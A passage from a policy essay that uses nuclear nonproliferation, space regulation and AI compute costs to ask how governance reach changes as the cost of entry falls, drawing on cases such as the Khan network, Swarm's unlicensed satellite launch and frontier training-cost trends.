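| Early IAEA safeguards, from 1957 | States that accepted checks on particular facilities | Single facilities, at first only research reactors |
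| NPT, in force from 1970 | Members without nuclear weapons; the recognised nuclear states promised not to spread them | All nuclear material that non-nuclear members declared |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, from 1974 | Exporting states and, through their laws, their firms | Sales of listed equipment and materials |
| Additional Protocol, after the discoveries in Iraq | States that chose to accept it | Undeclared sites as well as declared ones |
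| UN Security Council Resolution 1540, 2004 | Every state and, through national laws, private dealers | Exports and smuggling |

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would have given up its weapons once the international monopoly was in place. The plan needed the agreement of only one other great power, and it still failed. Andrei Gromyko, later the Soviet foreign minister, wrote that Stalin would never have given up building his own bomb and understood that Truman would not give up his.

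Two decades later the same two governments reached a bargain, because by then both had the bomb and neither wanted others to get it. After China's test, President Johnson asked the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, led by former deputy defence secretary Roswell Gilpatric, what to do about the spread of nuclear weapons. The committee reported that a major American effort had a good chance of halting or slowing the spread. It also warned that other countries would be unlikely to forgo nuclear weapons indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race.

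*Preventing an Era of Nuclear Anarchy* (2025), a Belfer Center report by a task force of former American officials and scholars, says the United States and the Soviet Union "effectively colluded" to keep nuclear weapons from their own friends. Both had interests all over the world, so they had more to lose than most states if others acquired the weapons.

The NPT came out of this bargain, but many of the states it was aimed at stayed out. Argentina, Brazil, China, France, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all declined to join at first. Robichaud compares the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. The treaty could start without those countries because the necessary parties were the superpowers, which supplied much of the world's nuclear technology and protected many of the governments that might have wanted a bomb.

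The treaty also left enrichment legal, so its members could acquire the means to build a bomb. According to Wood and colleagues, an enrichment plant that fuels one commercial reactor could instead make enough material for dozens of weapons a year, and might do so before other governments had time to react. Economic arguments against national plants are weak, because even if a country paid three times the market price to enrich its own uranium, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more, and it would no longer depend on foreign fuel. The inspectors therefore had to watch a growing number of countries that could build a bomb if they decided to.

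India's nuclear test in 1974 exposed a different gap. India had never signed the NPT, so the treaty's rules didn't apply to it. Exporters responded with control at the source. They agreed on a list of items that they would sell only under safeguards, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership of the NPT also rose, from 46 countries to 91 by 1975.

Inspectors still checked only what governments told them about. Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* reports that this system repeatedly missed secret facilities, although other governments discovered the weapons programmes, or the countries running them gave them up, before they produced a bomb. Iraq came close to building one while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. After the 1991 war exposed Iraq's programme, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider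 access and makes it much easier for them to investigate suspicious sites. National intelligence agencies provide much of the information about where to look.

Experts disagree about how well this can work against centrifuges. Kemp considers a secret plant extremely hard to detect because it is small and uses little power. At a Wilson Center event, a speaker named Lewis argued that the Iraqi, Iranian, North Korean and Libyan programmes had escaped notice because most Western experts weren't looking. Until the mid-1990s, they thought centrifuges were too complex for developing countries, although a secret Union Carbide study had concluded otherwise in 1960. If Lewis is right, universal adoption of the protocol and better intelligence would repair much of the damage.

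Baker finds no known major failure where the Additional Protocol applies. That is encouraging, but the record would not include undetected cheating, and a government with something to hide can refuse to sign. Iran signed in 2003 and complied for a while, but never ratified the protocol.

### The Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German enrichment company. He copied its centrifuge blueprints, took them to Pakistan and used his European contacts to build the plant that supplied the country's first bomb. The National Security Archive notes that an international understanding on centrifuges had been in effect since 1960 but did not prevent the theft.

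The United States and its allies made only half-hearted efforts to slow Pakistan's nuclear programme because they wanted the country's help in the Cold War.

Khan then became a supplier. He sold old Pakistani parts and designs to Iran and Libya, and passed the technology to North Korea. Iraq turned him down because it suspected a sting. His sales were worse for export controls, which relied on agreement among exporters, than one more nuclear state would have been. Pakistan was outside both the treaty and the suppliers' group, so buyers could get scarce parts and designs from a supplier bound by neither.

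The Security Council responded with Resolution 1540, which requires every country to strictly control its exports and make private proliferation a crime. The rules now also apply to machine-tool dealers and freight agents in countries with no nuclear industry. Wood and colleagues point out that poor governments struggle to enforce such laws, and that people with the relevant skills can still be hired.

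Each of these changes followed a failure, and together they greatly increased the number of regulated entities, much as supporters of the second position would expect. But governments kept trying to control materials and equipment, watching more places and more people, rather than moving enforcement to the point of use. Once a state has a finished bomb, others can do very little to control how it uses the bomb, except deter it.

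### Iran and the worried allies

Cheap, concealable enrichment has mattered most in Iran, whose centrifuge programme stayed secret for more than 15 years. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities. In September the Belfer Center's task force judged that the strikes had set the programme back, but that Iran reportedly still had uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, and probably some advanced centrifuges. Iran had also expelled the IAEA's inspectors, which made it harder to tell whether it was rebuilding.

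Bombing a plant raises the cost of entry, but it may also give a government more reason to want a bomb. The task force thought the attacks might have strengthened the Iranian government's belief that it needed one. Other governments could draw the same conclusion from the violent fall of the regimes in Iraq and Libya, both of which had given up their programmes.

Apart from Iran, the task force considered American allies and partners the most plausible new nuclear states. It reported that people in Poland, Germany and South Korea were discussing how to depend less on the United States, including by acquiring nuclear weapons, but it found no public evidence that any of the three governments had decided to acquire them. Cooperation between the great powers was also breaking down, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons was due to expire in February 2026.

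Germans are discussing a bomb in the 2020s because they have become less sure that the United States would defend them, not because enrichment has become cheaper. In 1960 American officials already thought West Germany had the most advanced centrifuge programme in the world, and Union Carbide used Germany as its example of a country that could succeed in five years. Germany was on the Pentagon's list in 1963, and a German partner has helped run Urenco since the 1970s.

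Forecasts of a wave of new nuclear states have failed at least twice. Many members of the task force also spent their careers maintaining American alliances, so they may be inclined to see danger when those alliances weaken. But the earlier forecasters assumed that countries would build nuclear weapons if they could, while the task force is worried about losing alliances that probably kept countries from doing so.

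### What the record supports

Supporters of the first position can take encouragement from how few governments had to agree at the start. Two superpowers set up a regime that nearly every country eventually joined, and a group of exporters tightened it without asking their customers. Controls on material also seem to have delayed some of the governments that most wanted a bomb. But the scarcity did not last, because at least 13 countries made their own centrifuges and one engineer used stolen blueprints to become a second source of supply.

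This mostly matches what the second position predicts, except that large numbers of new entrants never appeared. Few states wanted the bomb even when enrichment was cheap, and in Sytsma's model a regime can survive under that condition. It would be rash to expect a regime to survive in the same way for a technology that most governments and firms want.

The third position best explains the number of nuclear states, particularly why many rich countries that could have built a bomb at any time since the 1960s have not. It explains Libya and Iraq less well, because both wanted a bomb and failed to build one. The motives it relies on also resulted partly from expensive policies, such as keeping American troops and nuclear weapons in Europe. If those policies end, cheap enrichment could matter more than it has so far, because a government that decided it wanted a bomb would no longer need a plant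 on the scale of Oak Ridge to build one.

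## Space: whom the rules reach now that launch is cheap

Cheaper enrichment brought few new nuclear states, because few governments wanted the bomb. Demand for satellites has been far stronger, and governments, companies and universities bought them in large numbers as building and launching them became cheaper. Space can therefore show what happens to rules written for a few states when the cost of entry falls and many actors want to enter.

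The central rules are in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. It lets every state explore and use space, forbids any state to claim territory there, and bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit.

### Two drafts from two capitals

Sources disagree about how many states had launched satellites when diplomats wrote the Outer Space Treaty. *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves* (Barentine and Venkatesan, 2026) counts only the United States and the Soviet Union, and *Governing Outer Space* (Sandler, 2025) counts three states. Three is correct, because France had launched its Astérix satellite on its own rocket in November 1965. But Sandler uses the same number for the companion treaties concluded up to 1975, and by then Japan, China and Britain had launched satellites too.

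The negotiators of the Outer Space Treaty worked from two drafts, one American and one Soviet. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, recounts that President Johnson proposed a treaty in May 1966 and that both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador to the United Nations, recalled that the two governments had agreed on 80% of the text before talks opened in Geneva in July. Much of the text came, sometimes word for word, from the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and from UN resolutions on space.

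Two disputes delayed agreement on the rest of the treaty. The Americans wanted access at all times to any base on the Moon, while the Soviets would allow only reciprocal visits. The Soviets also wanted any country that let one treaty member build a satellite-tracking station on its soil to offer the same to every other member. Brazil, Mexico, Japan and Australia, which had tracking agreements with the United States, objected. Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, warned that if the Soviets insisted, the two superpowers might be the only countries to sign. The Soviets eventually dropped the tracking-station demand, and the Americans accepted reciprocal visits with advance notice.

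Developing nations had some influence on the Outer Space Treaty, although Barentine and Venkatesan write that the process wholly shut them out. Brazil persuaded the superpowers to move the principle that exploration should benefit all countries from the preamble to the first article, where it had legal force. But India failed to extend the weapons ban to conventional arms, which left the superpowers with most of their military options. Liberia's president also proposed halting space exploration for up to ten years, without success.

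The UN General Assembly approved the treaty unanimously in December 1966, and the US Senate followed in April by 88 votes to none.

### A ban on weapons nobody needed

Many scholars think agreement came easily because the treaty banned what neither superpower wanted or could yet do well. The historian Walter McDougall called the treaty "all show and no substance" as a way of keeping space peaceful. The Chicago Tribune pointed out at the time that nobody would gain from a military base on the Moon.

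Senate testimony from American officials supports this view. Cyrus Vance, speaking for the administration, admitted that without inspections in orbit, the Soviets could put a few nuclear weapons there without Washington knowing. He thought so few would pose no significant threat.

The Soviet Union was also testing a weapon that came close to breaking the ban. Two days before the signing, it successfully flew a missile designed to carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth in orbit and then drop it on a target. Some officials at NASA and the State Department considered this a clear violation, but the US government chose to read the treaty narrowly. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, argued that the missile did not violate it because the warhead would not complete an orbit.

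The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit still has value. Such weapons might have become attractive later, and it is easier to get a government to forgo a weapon than to scrap one it has already paid for. Supporters of early space law had drawn this lesson from the failure to control the atomic bomb in the 1940s. But the ban's survival doesn't show whether it would hold if states badly wanted the weapons. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026) makes a similar point about the Antarctic Treaty, which has lasted while nobody has found a way to make much money in Antarctica.

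### Who answers for a private satellite

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty covers private actors, which it calls "non-governmental entities", although Sandler writes that the treaty does not mention them. The American company AT&T already had a communications satellite in orbit in 1962. The Soviet Union had wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted room for companies. Under the compromise in Article VI, companies may operate in space, but each state is responsible for what its own companies do there and must subject them to "authorization and continuing supervision".

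This arrangement let the treaty cover thousands of satellites without a new negotiation. Each new satellite company adds to a national regulator's workload, but no additional government has to consent to the treaty.

Two other agreements fill in the design:

| Rule | What states must do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty | Authorise and supervise their private operators | Each state decides how strict to be |
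| Article VII and the Liability Convention of 1972 | Pay for damage caused by objects they launched | For a collision in orbit, the victim has to prove fault |
| Registration Convention of 1975 | Keep a register of the objects they launch and inform the UN | Registration requires nobody's approval |

A "launching state" can be the state that launches an object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility, so one satellite may have several. If the object causes damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, a launching state has to pay even if it did nothing wrong. Liability for a collision in orbit depends on fault, which Sandler points out is close to impossible to prove because states have never agreed on what counts as careful conduct there.

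According to the Wilson Center's *The Global Legal Landscape of Space*, a state has invoked the Liability Convention only once, after the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive material over northern Canada in 1978. The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. Only governments can bring claims under the convention, so a firm that loses a satellite depends on its government to file one.

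No international inspectorate checks what is in orbit. The International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and some orbital positions, but it can't authorise or forbid a satellite. Sandler thinks no spacefaring country would accept supranational supervision. Enforcement therefore depends on national law. The Wilson Center warns that operators may look for a country with lenient rules, much as shipowners register vessels under flags of convenience.

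### Cheaper rockets and smaller satellites

80,000 Hours' *Space governance* puts the cost of launching a kilogram at roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and less than $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy, a fall of about 97%. The apparent size of the fall depends on how the cost is calculated. *Space Launch to Low Earth Orbit* (Roberts, 2022) divides the cost of a launch dedicated to one customer by the most the rocket can carry to low Earth orbit, in 2021 dollars, so a customer who fills only half the rocket pays twice the quoted figure per kilogram. Its figures for some older vehicles also include development costs, which makes the fall look steeper.

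Starting from the Shuttle also exaggerates the fall in launch costs, because the Shuttle was unusually expensive and carried a crew. Marcuzzi and Terzi put the average cost across launches at about $87,000 per kilogram in 1960, $15,000 in the early 2000s and less than $4,000 by 2025. That is roughly a fourfold fall since the early 2000s.

Satellites have also shrunk, which helped the smallest operators more than cheaper rockets did. At the average launch price of the early 2000s, a one-tonne satellite cost $15 million to launch, while a one-kilogram satellite would have cost $15,000 if anyone had been willing to sell such a small share of a rocket's capacity.

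By January 1967, three states had launched satellites themselves. In about 2021, the Wilson Center counted 14 countries that could do so and 72 that claimed to have a space agency. By mid-2025, according to 80,000 Hours, more than 10,000 satellites were operating in low orbit. A year later, SpaceX alone had close to 10,000, with 42,000 planned. Marcuzzi and Terzi put the number of private space start-ups in the tens of thousands, though many will never operate a satellite.

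### Swarm's four satellites

In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) does much of the supervision Article VI requires. Its authority comes from a 1934 law on radio. As the FCC's *Satellite Licensing and Enforcement Involving Non-Governmental Entities* explains, a private operator needs a licence before it can transmit. To get one, it has to describe the satellite's orbit and how it will avoid leaving debris, as well as the frequencies it will use. Since a satellite is of little use without a radio, the licence requirement gives the FCC power over nearly every private American operator.

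Swarm Technologies, a Silicon Valley start-up, tested that hold. It wanted to connect devices through a constellation of tiny satellites and, according to IEEE Spectrum, hoped to do so for as little as a hundredth of the cost of existing services. Its first four satellites, the SpaceBEEs, were each a quarter of the size of a standard CubeSat, a ten-centimetre cube.

In November 2017 Swarm's co-founder, Sara Spangelo, delivered the SpaceBEE satellites to Spaceflight, a Seattle company that arranges shared launches, and they went on to India. The next month the FCC rejected Swarm's application because it thought nobody could reliably track such small objects. An Indian rocket launched them anyway in January 2018. IEEE Spectrum, which broke the story, reported that India's space agency had listed them as American without naming an operator. Swarm exchanged signals with them for more than a week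 through ground stations in Georgia.

Swarm admitted the launch only after the FCC had discovered it (FCC, *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc*, 2018). The FCC had already approved Swarm's next four satellites, but on 7 March 2018 an FCC official emailed the company to say that the agency was suspending that approval while it considered whether Swarm was fit to hold a licence (*STA 0026-EX-ST-2018 Grant Set Aside*, 2018). Investigators also learned that Swarm had run unlicensed radio tests with weather balloons and, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2019), with cars driving around Palo Alto.

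The FCC then allowed the company to resume operations in stages. In August the FCC (2018) allowed it to contact the SpaceBEEs, but only to collect orbital and tracking data. In September it approved three new satellites, which flew on a SpaceX rocket on 3 December. Later that month Swarm settled the case by admitting the violations, paying $900,000 and accepting a five-year compliance plan. For three years, it also had to notify the FCC before each launch.

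*FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch* (Henry, 2018) quotes FCC commissioner Michael O'Rielly, who doubted that the fine was large enough to deter anyone but expected the bad press to do so. The suspended approval was probably a greater threat than the fine or the press, because Swarm planned a constellation of 100 satellites and couldn't have built a legal American business on it without further licences. According to Fortune (2018), the settlement also helped other small-satellite companies by making clearer what they could launch.

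The tracking problems the FCC had feared didn't occur. That December, Spangelo wrote that the US Air Force and a private company, LeoLabs, had consistently tracked all seven of Swarm's satellites. But the FCC's refusal to license the SpaceBEEs hadn't stopped their launch in India, because Spaceflight had relied on its customers to obtain their own licences. Spaceflight later began checking the licences itself. India also had a reason to check, since it was a launching state for the SpaceBEEs and could have been liable for any damage they caused.

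The start-up Swarm got into orbit without permission by putting very small satellites on a shared rocket that wasn't reusable. Rules for small operators would therefore have come under strain even if SpaceX had never landed a booster.

### DISH and the satellite that ran low on fuel

Five years later the FCC penalised a company for breaking the terms of its licence. DISH, an American television company, launched EchoStar-7 in 2002 into geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. Operators are supposed to move old satellites out of this crowded orbit. In a plan that the FCC approved in 2012, DISH promised to raise EchoStar-7 to 300 kilometres above the orbit at the end of its mission.

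DISH expected to make the move in May 2022. That February it found that the satellite had very little propellant left, and it raised the satellite only about 122 kilometres. In October 2023 the FCC (2023) announced its first penalty over space debris. DISH admitted liability, paid $150,000 and agreed to improve how it tracks propellant and plans disposal.

EchoStar-7 remains where DISH left it, out of control about 22,000 miles up, and the FCC says moving or refuelling it isn't currently practicable. One badly placed satellite poses a relatively small risk, but every failure adds to it.

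An operator that saves enough fuel to dispose of its satellite has to retire it earlier and give up the income from its last months of service. If that income is greater than the likely fine, an operator that cares only about money will use up the fuel. The FCC faulted DISH for failing to reserve enough fuel and to allow for errors in measuring it, but did not accuse the company of deliberately using up the fuel.

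### How far a licence reaches

Licensing gives a regulator the most power before launch, when it can still demand a different design or refuse permission. After launch, its power comes mainly from the company's need for more licences and for customers. That was enough to make Swarm comply within a year, but an operator that is closing its business or retiring its last satellite has less reason to comply.

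Operators' need for customers also extends the FCC's reach abroad, because the agency applies its debris rules to foreign operators that want access to the American market. For satellites launched after 29 September 2024, the rules require operators to dispose of those in low orbit within five years of the end of their mission. A foreign operator with no American business can ignore the rules unless its own government adopts similar ones. The FCC also doesn't license the US government's own satellites.

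This is control at the point of use, and it works partly because most operators don't want to hide. They need frequencies free of interference, and their satellites are visible to anyone with good enough tracking equipment. But a group that wanted to cause damage in orbit would worry much less about losing its licence, so someone would have to stop it before launch.

### Many operators, few rockets

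Launch remains a scarce input. Marcuzzi and Terzi calculate, in a working paper for Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, that SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit rose from below 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025. Its share of the American market reached 94%, and China's main state-owned space company had 93% of the Chinese market.

The global figure overstates how much other operators depend on SpaceX, because 72% of its launches in 2025 carried satellites for its own internet service, Starlink. If those launches carried an average load, Starlink accounted for about 58% of all mass sent to orbit, and SpaceX still launched a little over half of the rest.

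Reusable rockets lowered launch prices but also made it harder for new launch companies to compete. They cost a great deal to develop and pay off only if they fly often, but for decades high launch prices kept demand too low for frequent flights. SpaceX created its own demand with Starlink, which needed hundreds of launches. Those launches spread the development cost and gave the company practice, and the lower costs then made a larger satellite constellation affordable. Although operating a satellite has become cheap, a serious rival to SpaceX would still need both a reusable rocket and enough cargo to fly it often.

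Governments also depend on SpaceX, which is NASA's main launch provider and supports American military and intelligence work. When President Trump threatened to cut the company's government contracts in 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, threatened to retire the Dragon capsule, which would have cut the US government off from the International Space Station. Musk could make this threat because NASA had no ready replacement for Dragon, though he soon withdrew it.

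This concentration could help regulators control who gets into orbit. If the few companies that sell or arrange launches all checked licences, as Spaceflight now does, an unlicensed operator would have trouble finding a launch. American regulators already check whether the cargo on a commercial launch has the approvals it needs. Only the countries with working rockets would have to cooperate, but all of them would need to, because an operator without a licence at home could otherwise launch from another country, as Swarm did from India.

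Regulating the launch provider itself is harder. Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that a government competing with China has little reason to restrain the company that gives it a lead. They compare SpaceX with the East India Companies, the trading companies that European states chartered from around 1600. Governments tolerated their growing power for fear of losing ground to rivals, and intervened only once the harm was hard to ignore. The comparison has limits, because the British company governed territory and waged war on another continent, whereas SpaceX launches mostly from American soil and can't fly without American permission. But the government has less leverage over SpaceX if withholding that permission would mean losing ground to China.

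For that reason, Marcuzzi and Terzi focus on reducing the government's dependence without making the company less competitive. The US government could, for example, attach conditions to its contracts or pay to keep a second launch provider in business. A spare provider costs money even in years when nobody needs it, so its funding is easy to cut.

### Making rules for the Moon

The Moon Agreement of 1979 and the Artemis Accords of 2020 are attempts to make rules for a larger group of countries. The Outer Space Treaty bars states from owning any part of the Moon but leaves open whether a company may mine it and sell what it finds. Both later agreements concern that question.

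The Moon Agreement treats the Moon's resources as the common heritage of mankind and calls for an international regime to manage mining and share the benefits. Only a handful of states ratified it, and Sandler notes that none was a spacefaring power. The consent of countries that might one day mine the Moon mattered most, but they had the least reason to ratify because they would have to share the proceeds with countries that couldn't mine it.

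The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles that the United States drew up with several partners. Under them, extracting resources does not count as claiming territory, and operators can set up "safety zones" around their sites to prevent interference. The Accords had 59 signatories when Sandler wrote in December 2025 and 67 by mid-2026. Signing is easy because it creates no legal duty and needs no vote in a legislature. Signing also brings a country closer to the American lunar programme.

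The Accords' ability to prevent a dispute depends more on which countries sign than on how many. The most attractive sites are a few places near the Moon's poles where ice is likely, so an agreement on safety zones has to include the countries that can get there. By Barentine and Venkatesan's count, five have landed on the Moon, if Russia inherits the Soviet record. The United States, India and Japan have signed the Accords, but China and Russia have not and are promoting a rival framework. A Chinese mission would have no obligation to respect an American safety zone beyond the general duties in the 1967 treaty.

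Even countries that agree to voluntary rules may not follow them fully. In 2019 a UN committee agreed on guidelines for keeping space usable, which include sharing data and reducing debris. Officials from several national space agencies told Sandler that they decide how far to follow the guidelines by weighing the costs and benefits.

Sandler proposes that the Outer Space Treaty's members meet regularly, so they could agree on what its terms mean. Such agreements could make the treaty more precise without a formal amendment that every legislature would have to approve. Repeated meetings might also help technical experts settle narrow questions, such as how to dispose of satellites. But governments disagree about who should profit from mining, and they would still disagree when they met.

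### Where this leaves the three positions

The space treaties give some support to the view that governments should settle the rules while few can enter the field. Before private launches were common, the two superpowers drafted a treaty that 118 states now accept. But they accepted few limits on anything they wanted to do, so the treaty is little evidence of whether a small group would give up something valuable.

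The space treaties were never meant to keep newcomers out, so space is not a clean test of the prediction that control at the source fails as costs fall. Export controls on missile technology restricted who could build rockets, but most satellite operators buy a launch instead. The FCC's cases support the advice to prepare for enforcement against users. They also suggest that such enforcement can begin while the input is still scarce, with a launch broker checking licences that a regulator issues.

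Motives and visibility explain more of the history of space regulation than cost does. The superpowers banned nuclear weapons in orbit, which they didn't want, but failed to ban anti-satellite weapons because they wanted them and a ban would have been hard to verify. Swarm returned to compliance because it wanted to run a lawful business, and tracking networks could follow even its tiny satellites.

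Debris may be harder to regulate than nuclear weapons in orbit have been. A satellite that breaks up endangers others near its altitude, whoever owns them, so a rule on disposal needs the cooperation of every state with a large fleet. Today that is mainly the United States, whose operators run most of the active satellites. If other countries build large constellations, more governments will have to agree on how to dispose of satellites, even if they all still depend on a few rockets.

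## AI: is entry becoming dearer or cheaper?

In space, running a satellite became cheap, but launching one still depends on a few companies. AI has a similar split between building the most capable system, which costs more every year, and matching an older one, which costs less. Both can be true because the most capable systems keep improving.

Supporters of the first position rely mainly on the rising cost of developing frontier AI, which limits how many developers governments have to regulate. Supporters of the second rely on the falling cost of reproducing older capabilities, which can stay dangerous. Supporters of the third distinguish frontier developers from imitators, because a frontier developer's data centres are much easier to find than the few computers an imitator may need.

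### The cost of the newest systems

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. GPT-4 (2023) took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or arithmetic operations, to train. The largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, a 24-fold increase in a little over two years, or almost fourfold a year.

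Nobody outside the companies seems to have extended this series to the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI's table of capability scores has training-compute estimates for Grok 4, GPT-5 and many open-weight models, but none for GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 4.7. The fivefold trend is therefore a projection for the newest systems.

The trend may have slowed. GPT-5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 on Epoch's index, although Epoch speculatively estimates that it used only about an eighth as much training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, some observers suspect that Grok 4 lacked other companies' algorithmic improvements. Those companies use a lot of compute on experiments before committing to a long, expensive training run. An entrant also has to pay for experiments or get the results some other way, so entry costs more than the size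 of the final run suggests.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) puts the cost of training GPT-3 at about $4.6 million in 2020 and the reported cost of GPT-4 at up to $100 million in 2023. More recent figures cover companies' total compute, including what customers use. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI.

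Only part of this spending goes to training. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) assumes that developers use 40% of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 to train the models they release, though published estimates of this share vary widely. If the same share applies to Anthropic's spending, it now spends about $16 billion a year on training.

Data centres have grown with the budgets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is 17 times the number that Scher and colleagues considered hard to hide at a single site, although OpenAI spreads its chips over more than one site. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the cost of the clusters then under construction on the order of $10 billion each. If investment in the largest cluster keeps tripling every year, it will reach about $200 billion by 2030.

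Few organisations can compete at that scale. Even Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. This suggests that the leaders are hard to match even for a large company with its own chips, though comparing two sites can't show how far behind China is as a whole.

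Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected the big cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in AI this year. Compute is getting cheaper, but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps rising. A company doesn't need to have the money already. The largest developers plan projects that cost far more than the companies earn, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's experience that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. An entrant therefore needs investors who believe in it, and a newcomer may find it harder to attract them than a company already near the frontier would.

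### The cost of matching an older one

Pilz and colleagues give two examples of the falling cost of achieving a given AI capability. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. In 2022, the company Mosaic claimed it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of what GPT-3 had cost two years earlier, a fall of a little over threefold a year.

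Better hardware and better algorithms have both made it cheaper to reach a given level of performance. The computing a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, or risen 1.4-fold a year. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed for the image test every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Multiplied together, the two gains would cut the cost about 3.6-fold a year, close to the rate in the examples.

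Estimates for language models vary much more. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025), the compute needed for a given performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use for their draft treaty is within that range, and sixfold is at the top. Both rates are meant to include better algorithms but not cheaper chips.

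Estimates of how fast followers catch up are much higher, from 16- to 60-fold a year. They compare the compute used for successive models that reach the same test score, so they include everything that helps a follower, such as better data, the outputs of leading models and training on similar tests. This measure may be more relevant to a government worried about who can get a capability, but it is also much less certain.

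The choice of rate makes a large difference. If a capability costs $100 million to reproduce and the price falls by a factor of g each year, it reaches $1 million after ln 100 / ln g years:

| Yearly fall in price | Time from $100 million to $1 million |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

A government has roughly one parliamentary term to prepare if the price falls threefold a year, but might still be consulting on a bill when time runs out if it falls 60-fold a year. A control that triples the price delays entry by a year at the threefold rate and by only about three months at the 60-fold rate. The example assumes that the whole price falls as fast as the compute requirement. Cheaper chips would make it fall faster, while salaries and failed experiments would slow the fall.

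Epoch's table shows why the higher rates are hard to pin down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Three months later, an updated version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got almost the same score with an estimated 4 × 10²⁴. An eightfold fall in three months would amount to an implausible fall of over 4,000-fold a year. Companies differ in efficiency at any given time, so a rate calculated from a few models depends heavily on which ones the analyst picks. A reliable estimate needs many models over several years, but most leading models no longer have published compute figures.

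Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost per unit of output fell by 90% over 18 months, or about 4.6-fold a year. Companies usually charge by the token, which is a word or piece of a word, but the price of a finished task can fall much less than the price of a token. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a model uses five times as many to reason through a problem, the cost of the task only halves. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues say that the cost per task is falling too, but that it grows faster than the length of the task.

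For a dangerous task, the current price may matter more than how fast it is falling. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers found in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. Many criminals could already afford that, so a further fall in price would bring such attacks within reach of few others.

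### Why cheaper training does not close the gap

As Choussat's example of the 1,000 chips showed, falling costs help the leaders as well as the followers. Pilz and colleagues express the same idea in a simple model. The money an actor invests, i, buys a quantity of compute that depends on the price of hardware, and its algorithms turn that compute into performance, p:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here f_h converts dollars into compute and f_a converts compute into performance. As both improve over time, a given level of performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given sum buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

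Suppose a capability costs $3 billion to train and the price falls threefold each year. A company that spends $1 billion on training can get the capability after one year, a firm with $10 million after 5.2 years, and an individual with $10,000 after 11.5 years. The number of actors with the capability keeps growing. But by the time the smaller firm gets it, the company's $1 billion buys 100 times as much training as the capability requires, so the company has probably trained something better.

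The gap would be wider without two of the model's assumptions. The model holds each actor's budget constant, but the leaders' spending is growing three- or fourfold a year. It also assumes that everyone has the same algorithms, but OpenAI, which published detailed information about GPT-2 in 2019, published almost none about GPT-4 in 2023. Other developers had to rediscover GPT-4's methods, hire OpenAI's staff or wait for a leak.

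The gap between leaders and followers would narrow on tasks where performance has a ceiling, because once the leaders reach it, cheaper training helps only the followers. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, for example. Some dangerous capabilities could also start outside the biggest companies. An early version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the compute of GPT-3. A similar program might help someone design a biological weapon, and it could be cheap from the start.

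### What the open-weight lag shows

One test of the model is how long open-weight AI models take to match closed ones. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. The gap in scores is about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch had put the lag at three months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis that uses a test called WeirdML, finds that open-weight models took more than a year to catch up with GPT-4.

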